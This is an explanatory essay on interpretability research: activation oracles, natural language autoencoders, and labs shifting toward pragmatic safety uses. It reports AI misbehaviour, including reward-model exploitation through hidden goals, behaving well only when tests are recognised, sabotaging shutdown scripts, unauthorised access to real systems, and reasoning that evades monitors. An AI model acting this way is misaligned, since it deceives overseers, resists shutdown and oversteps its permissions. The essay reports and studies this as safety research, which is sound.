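Nanda's other objection is harder to answer. Hindustan Times reports his worry that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could be harmless by itself but form part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. A correct description of each neuron wouldn't reveal this, just as a list of SAE latents doesn't show how they interact.

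Cammarata expects understanding to build on itself, because each explained neuron limits the possible explanations of its neighbours, as in a crossword. On this view, understanding a whole network could be easier than searching it for a vague concept such as deception. Cammarata suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but presents the idea as highly speculative.

The results may also depend on the text researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that safety researchers mainly need to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. It suggests testing neuron descriptions on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts, tokens that cause strange behaviour, and puzzles whose rules a model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than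 just reading the prompt does. The BERT neuron whose theme changed from one collection of texts to another is a reason to take this concern seriously.

Even if every description is right, the number of neurons involved can make complex behaviour hard to understand. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to explain the choice between two forms of a verb, and they say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They have since built a system that traces and describes circuits automatically.

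## Can a model's activations be translated into plain language?

Even when neurons or latents have automatic descriptions, a researcher still has to work out what they mean together. Several groups have tried to skip this step by translating a whole activation into words. An SAE can describe an activation only with the entries in its dictionary, whereas free text can describe combinations and relationships that have no entry.

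### Lists of likely words

The simplest translation methods are called lenses. A language model makes its prediction by multiplying its final activation by an "unembedding" matrix, $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It works badly in early layers because the same direction can mean different things in different layers.

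The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons, corrects for this. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ changes the model's final activations, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts to get one matrix per layer:

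$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the later layers usually turn the direction (1, 0) into (0, 1), the final direction for "spider". The logit lens gives the activation (1, 0) a "spider" score of 0, while the J-lens gives it a high one. The averaging is meant to pick out words that the activation makes the model likely to say in general, not just in one context.

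When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the J-lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, it listed "reward" and "bias". The commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) include an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model. But the basic J-lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A list of words also doesn't show how the words are related.

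### Questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer written questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. The question contains placeholder tokens, one for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

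$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The oracle learned from about a million examples of three tasks:

- **Hidden instructions:** it answered questions about a conversation in which the assistant had been told, for example, to act like a pirate.
- **Classification:** it answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive.
- **Context prediction:** it received activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and wrote the tokens that came before or after them. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

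The researchers then tested the oracles on models with hidden knowledge. In a test called Taboo, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model secretly followed instructions written in base64, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracle also beat an SAE-based method at identifying the gender a model assumed its user to be. But on one of these three tests, a method that didn't look inside the model did better than the oracle.

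These results are impressive because the oracles had trained only on activations from the ordinary versions of the models, and neither the prompts nor the oracles' training data contained the secrets. However, an oracle tends to answer even when it has little evidence. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that asking the same question repeatedly helps. On a version of Taboo, 46.6% of single answers were correct. When they sampled ten answers and kept only cases in which at least eight agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

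### Translating there and back

Training an oracle to answer questions about hidden instructions requires examples with known answers, and using the oracle requires a question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither. It translates an activation into text and the text back into an activation, and training rewards it for making the second activation close to the first. Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger proposed a similar design in 2023, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time as Anthropic developed the NLA.

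Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built Anthropic's version from two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation $h$ takes the place of one token. It writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the explanation. It runs the text through the model's layers up to the one that $h$ came from, then converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate, $\hat{h}$.
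3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error, $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent, because it has an input and a correct output. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because no gradient passes through a choice of words. It writes several explanations for each activation. If the reconstructor's errors on three of them are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely.

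This process failed when it started from unmodified copies of the model. The verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a token, so it wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read many text excerpts and write what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this "warm start", the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%, roughly the range of the large SAEs described earlier, though the models and layers differ.

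The warm start also explains why the text is readable. The reward depends only on reconstruction, so a private code could get as high a reward as readable text, and in some early runs without a warm start the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. With a warm start, the verbalizer begins with ordinary English, and training penalises it for moving far from its starting behaviour. It also can't copy the whole input, because the inputs are often longer than the explanations. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the text's ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information. The researchers expect that much heavier training could produce a code.

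### A Russian reply to an English prompt

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. An early version of Claude sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" was probably not the cause, because the NLA explanations referred to Russian before the model had reached that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model would reply in and almost never any other foreign language.

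The explanations suggested that the model was looking for signs of the user's "real" native language. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data. This independent confirmation is good evidence that NLAs can lead researchers to useful hypotheses. An oracle could also have detected Russian, but only if someone had thought to ask about it.

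Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs with other tools on the model from Anthropic's auditing game. The model has a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in reward models. An AI agent investigated it with different sets of tools, and won if it discovered that the model's odd habits came from knowledge of these flaws. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the model's training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs pointed to particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not to their common cause.

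This comparison gave the NLA an advantage over the SAE. The researchers trained both tools on general text, but the NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it could draw on what that model had already learned about the reward-model flaws. An auditor of a real model would have the same advantage, so the NLA's success may carry over to practice, but it doesn't show that a given activation contained everything the explanation mentioned. NLAs also didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd habits. When agents could search the part of the training data that described the flaws, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

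### How do NLAs differ from SAEs?

Both tools compress an activation and try to rebuild it, but they compress it into different things:

| | SAE | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | A small number of active latents from a fixed dictionary | Up to about 500 tokens of text |
| Unit of explanation | A latent, which someone still has to label | A claim in a sentence |
| Cost of reading one activation | One pass through a small network | Hundreds of tokens from a model as large as the one under study |
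| What people can check | How much each latent adds to the reconstruction, and which other texts activate it | Whether claims about the input are true, and whether edited explanations change the model's behaviour |

The compute NLAs need limits what they can do. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics cards, and reading every token becomes impractical in conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. SAEs and linear probes need less compute, so they are much better suited to continuous monitoring.

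Researchers can calculate exactly what each latent contributes to an SAE's reconstruction, even if the latent's label is wrong, but they can't do this for a phrase in an NLA's explanation or tell which part of the activation produced it. But an NLA doesn't have to assume that features are separate directions, so in principle it could describe a position on a curve that an SAE would divide among many latents.

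Researchers can test an explanation causally by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end its "grab it" couplet with "rabbit", as an earlier Claude model had. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the explanation, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the results to the model's activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model. It doesn't show that every statement in the explanation is true.

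### Invented explanations

The main objection to translation is that a language model can write convincing text whether or not the activation supports it. The verbalizer's explanation of the rabbit couplet, for example, included a false claim that the input contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project by researchers in the MATS training programme, quotes accuracy figures for Claude Opus 4.6 of 64% for claims about a text's general theme, 28% for claims about names and 24% for claims about details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes and distrust single details.

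A translator can also give a correct answer that doesn't reflect what the model under study knows. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 both when it read activations with the better method and when it read the original text instead. The translator could therefore have recovered the text from the activations and answered from its own knowledge. When the researchers gave the translator knowledge that the model under study lacked, the translator often reported that knowledge. The Taboo results are harder to explain this way, because the oracle had no secret word of its own to report.

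Accurate reconstruction doesn't rule out either problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a false description can still contain enough information to identify an activation. Similarly, a nickname can identify a person without describing them correctly.

The MATS researchers tested this by training an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B with a warm start made of false statements. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal NLA, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. For the normal NLA, 7.6% were plausible, a figure that had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning. The false explanations probably allowed good reconstruction partly because they usually quoted the last token correctly. An NLA whose warm start kept only the paragraph about the last token reached 67%. Training did remove useless content, such as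 a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage that the researchers had added to every example. The test used one small model and less data than Anthropic's, so the percentages may not apply to larger NLAs, but it shows that a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that an explanation is true.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found a similar gap using a reconstructor as the judge. The reconstructor ranked the explanation of the correct activation above one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that isn't clearly better than guessing. However, the experiment treats the verbalizer's original explanation as true, and any false claims it may contain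 would make the task harder.

### Claims about the model's own thinking

Readers can check a claim about the input against the input itself, but they have no text to compare with claims about what the model believes or plans, which are more valuable to an auditor. Anthropic's NLAs suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe the model's belief, so they tried to change it. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the NLA's figure, and steering the model towards or away from a sense of being tested moved the figure in the expected direction. The measure therefore seems to track something real, but the researchers don't treat 26% as a literal rate. On a test involving blackmail, the NLA detected the model's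 suspicion that it was being tested less often than the model openly expressed it, probably because the researchers examined only 50 tokens from each long response.

Knowing what a model represents may not explain why it acts. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a function's range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The agent predicted no better with activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs than it did by reading the conversation alone. The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. The agent couldn't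 use the tools to intervene on the model, so the result applies only to reading activations.

There is better evidence that explanations can contain information a model doesn't report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all 32 wordings they tried, Qwen guessed better from NLA explanations of its activations than from the text itself. The verbalizer may have worked out some answers from clues in the activations, so Qwen hadn't necessarily drawn those conclusions itself. Claude Opus 4.8 also did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger reader might make the NLA unnecessary for these questions.

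More training doesn't reliably improve the explanations. All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps, but some then fell while reconstruction kept improving. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that standard training makes explanations more useful but also adds unsupported details. Anthropic, by contrast, had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Lek and colleagues limited the increase in unsupported details by training explanations to capture a distribution of possible activations instead of a single one.

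Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. Doing it only briefly at the end made claims about the text substantially more accurate. But the language model that judged the claims could check them only against the text and its likely continuations. Claims about the inner state of the model being explained earned no reward or penalty, so this training does not directly favor true ones.

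## Should interpretability aim for full understanding or for immediate safety uses?

NLAs can suggest useful hypotheses, but researchers once hoped interpretability would provide much more. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described Anthropic's work on superposition as the foundation for a larger project, and SAEs became the main attempt to lay that foundation.

After SAEs gave disappointing results, Sharkey's group still aimed to decompose models completely and looked for a better tool, while other researchers began to doubt that goal. By the end of 2025, researchers were arguing more about the purpose of interpretability than about SAEs.

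### One layer of protection among several

Full understanding of models was appealing largely because it might expose deception. Neel Nanda once shared this ambition, but argues against relying on it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda thinks people can rarely be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations. The same problem applies equally to methods that only observe a model's behaviour, and Nanda is pessimistic about finding any reliable safeguard against an AI far more intelligent than people.

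Nanda therefore recommended combining many imperfect checks. Developers could have another language model read the model's written reasoning, or ask many copies of the model the same question without letting them coordinate and look for inconsistencies. They could edit the model's reasoning so that it seems to have concluded it isn't being tested. They could also set traps that tempt it to reveal its intentions. Interpretability would be a valuable addition to these checks.

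An extra check helps more if it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose two methods each miss 20% of deceptive models. If their failures are independent, both miss only 4% of the models, but if they miss the same ones, the second method adds nothing. Methods that examine a model's internals are promising extra checks because they might work when its behaviour looks innocent.

In September 2025, Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead, and that he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

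### Steering Claude away from the idea of a test

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind proposed a different aim in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025. Its eight authors include Lewis Smith, Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, who had each published influential criticisms of SAEs or of the assumptions behind them.

Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the model, had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When a small team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

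In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the new approach, Nanda (2025) explains that the researchers made this vector by subtracting the model's activations on a prompt like "you are talking to a real user" from its activations on one like "you're in a test". This is the difference-in-means method from AxBench with only one example in each group. SAEs did not beat it. DeepMind's team, which had worked on SAEs for most of 2024, says it would certainly have predicted then that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

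The 8% comes from artificial tests, and the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of them, so the figure doesn't estimate how often Claude misbehaves in ordinary use. The vector might also have contained something related to misalignment, in which case the steering itself caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind doubts this but considers it important to check. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to blackmail someone, so a model's silence about being tested doesn't show that the steering has worked.

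Still, researchers who knew how to work with activations partly repaired a safety test that had stopped working, without knowing how the model recognised tests. Nanda says the field's long effort to reverse-engineer models had been no use here.

### Proxy tasks and time limits

DeepMind's team wants interpretability to help prepare for AGI, artificial general intelligence, which doesn't exist yet. It therefore recommends choosing a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would clearly help, and then a proxy task, something that researchers can try on today's models to measure their progress. These are three of its examples:

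| Purpose | North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how well aligned future models are | Stop models acting differently when tested | Suppress test awareness in a current model |
| Catch an AI that is scheming | Identify hidden goals in powerful systems | Have investigators look for a goal that someone else trained into a model |
| Improve fine-tuning | Control what a model learns when the data contains a misleading cue | Train on data where every example has the cue, and stop the model learning it without changing the data |

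A proxy task is good if success on it makes researchers more confident that they are approaching the real goal. By this standard, reconstruction error was a bad proxy for SAEs. Google DeepMind says it learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable account of any activation. It could lower the error but didn't know what a lower error would make possible. It learned far more once it tried SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where they performed worse than linear probes.

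Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a task might differ from its goal, and to replace the task when it stops being informative.

Researchers who prefer to follow their curiosity can start without a proxy task, but the team advises them to set a time limit and aims for two weeks itself. At the end, they should look for an objective test of their findings, which can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention. If they can't find one, they should move on or extend the deadline once.

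The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. It did this when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal and had learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, so they investigated no further. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

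In a companion piece, Google DeepMind says it wants to do more investigations like this to determine whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused. It considers this more feasible than proving that a model is aligned, because investigators need only enough evidence about one incident, not proof that the model has no bad intentions anywhere. The team thinks interpretability is good at suggesting what drove a model's behaviour, but weak at giving a complete or precise explanation.

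The team doubted for several reasons that a complete understanding was achievable. SAEs still left large errors. Models can compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes such experiments hard to interpret. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use other software, so explaining a single prediction accounts for less of what they do. Overall, the team thinks that networks have some clear structure plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that most successes in interpretability come from the clear structure. It is willing to leave much of the long tail unexplained, though such an account would probably fail Greenblatt's 75% test.

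### Gao's case for the ambitious goal

Leo Gao of OpenAI, first author of the papers on TopK SAEs and weight-sparse transformers, replied on 5 December in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, giving his own opinion rather than OpenAI's position. He still wants researchers to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work, though he accepts that this might be impossible.

Gao compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers inspect a program while it runs. Without one, they often print a few values at a time and learn only a little from each attempt. A debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would similarly help answer questions that behaviour can't settle, such as whether a model is scheming.

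He also expects AGI to be very different from current models. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. For example, nobody knows whether the steering-vector method used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 will work on a model that recognises tests in some other way.

Gao disagrees that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can test their written descriptions of latents in much the way Greenblatt proposed, and they can check whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Existing methods all score exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and can gradually make them stricter.

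As evidence of progress, Gao compares OpenAI's weight-sparse models with a well-known 2022 circuit for sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. The weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about six channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because OpenAI trained those models to be easy to interpret. He hopes researchers can next build a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and use what they learn to understand GPT-2.

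DeepMind and Gao disagree mainly about what counts as progress. DeepMind wants to judge ambitious research by what it lets people do, while Gao would also judge it by how much of the model it explains. Partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as trained ones on several easy internal metrics, which supports DeepMind's distrust of such metrics. Gao's stricter tests would be harder to pass by accident, but if every method scores zero on them, they can't show which method is improving.

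Like Hendrycks and Hiscott, one commenter thought a model too detailed for anyone to understand fully. To answer even one question about it with certainty, researchers would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer. If they settle for well-supported answers instead, their goal begins to resemble the pragmatic one. The commenter still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, partly because they seem more likely to apply to future systems.

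Another commenter argued that ambitious work is likely to achieve more in the long run. If developers use a signal inside a model to detect bad behaviour, then train or select models that don't trigger it, they may end up with models that hide the behaviour. Someone who understands the cause could correct it directly. DeepMind shares part of this concern and warns in its companion piece that enough training pressure will defeat any method that uses a model's internals to influence what it learns.

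Others are more hopeful than DeepMind that full understanding is achievable. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* shares Potts's view that networks should be easier to study than living things, and Cammarata has since become even more hopeful.

### Do quick wins crowd out breakthroughs?

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader worried that its way of choosing projects would steer people away from important discoveries. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another reader answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. A third noted that open-ended curiosity also contributed heavily to today's risks from AI.

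DeepMind's team anticipated the objection and concedes that it might be right. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but agree that some people should do it. They argue that researchers already do too much of this work relative to its value because they enjoy it, so the next person to join the field should probably do something more practical. They also describe the two-week limit as a point to decide whether to continue, so researchers can work on a hard problem for years as long as they change their approach when it isn't working.

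The team's own examples partly support the objection. Lindsey's work on test awareness began with curiosity about what would happen if researchers steered Claude towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told DeepMind that objective tasks are useful for checking a final result but not very helpful along the way. In another project Lindsey supervised, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, and eventually found a direction in activation space that seemed to represent it. DeepMind accepts that this project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had insisted on a proxy task from the start. It attributes the researchers' success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

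*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later essay by a critic of the new approach, argues that judging methods by tasks selects for the wrong thing. Because interpretability methods take more effort than simpler alternatives, researchers will keep only those that perform better on a task, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. DeepMind answers that a task can itself test understanding, as when researchers predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving someone. Such tests work well for specific claims about behaviour, but less well for basic research, which may not produce a useful prediction for years.

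The team acknowledges that it is, strictly speaking, giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on making AGI go well. It wants ambitious interpretability research to continue as one approach among several.

### Anthropic's change a year later

Anthropic remained the best-known supporter of the ambitious goal until 3 December 2026, when Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had changed course too. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. DeepMind's horizon is much longer, at about ten years, though it especially values work that proves useful in two to five.

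One reason is that developers may be losing their simplest way of checking what a model is thinking, which is to read its written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the thinking happens only in the activations, monitors will have to examine the activations.

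The team also has real incidents to investigate. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases during cybersecurity tests. The models' usual safeguards had been deliberately switched off, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a separate test, this time with intentional internet access. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

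Investigators can use records of a model's actions to establish what it did, but a claim that it engaged in motivated reasoning is about how it reached its decision. Interpretability researchers can help test such claims. Lindsey says the team has recently put significant effort into these investigations and into explaining the causes to the public.

The difficulty of the earlier goal also contributed to the change. Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved hard, while translating activations into text is proving more tractable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already used NLAs in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic now bases monitors for deployed models on tools of this general kind. But the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Nanda had argued something similar about interpretability in general.

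Anthropic is continuing some basic science, particularly on how models think and how they generalize from training to new situations. Its researchers have also kept working on the older problem of reading a network like a computer program. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies an obstacle that would remain even with a perfect dictionary of features. Unrelated features can appear to be connected because they share the residual stream.

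The three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart show how this happens. If one part of a model writes feature B to the stream and a later part reads feature A, the later part receives −0.5 for every unit of B. Someone examining the weights would see a fairly strong connection, even if the model never uses it. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored such connections by how much they affect the model's output and whether they help. If researchers could reliably identify the useless connections, they could remove them and read the remaining circuits.

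### Failed methods or urgency?

The two companies ended up with similar priorities, but they emphasise different reasons:

| | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Anthropic, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier goal | Near-complete reverse-engineering | Full decomposition into interpretable parts |
| New focus | Proxy tasks tied to the safety of future AI | Monitoring models and finding the causes of bad behaviour |
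| What continues | SAEs for exploration, and some curiosity-driven research | Basic science of how models think and generalise |
| Main reason given | Disappointing progress, and models that now allow better tests | Urgent safety work |

DeepMind changed direction mostly because its methods had disappointed it. It had already cut back its work on SAEs in March 2025, and it later came to doubt the goal they were meant to serve. But it didn't abandon SAEs, and it announced Gemma Scope 2 three weeks after publishing its pragmatic vision. Anthropic puts more weight on what its safety teams need now. These explanations overlap, because if the methods for understanding models had worked faster, a company would have less reason to choose between that work and investigating incidents.

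Urgency alone doesn't favour practical work either. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used urgency to argue for understanding AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. The team changed its judgement about which research would be ready in time.

The decline of readable reasoning also affects DeepMind's advice to start with the simplest method. Its researchers could explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown without looking inside the model because the model's written reasoning showed what had confused it. DeepMind warned in a 2025 companion piece that this evidence was fragile and that future models might reason in vectors instead of words. With such models, researchers following the same advice would have to turn to the activations much sooner.
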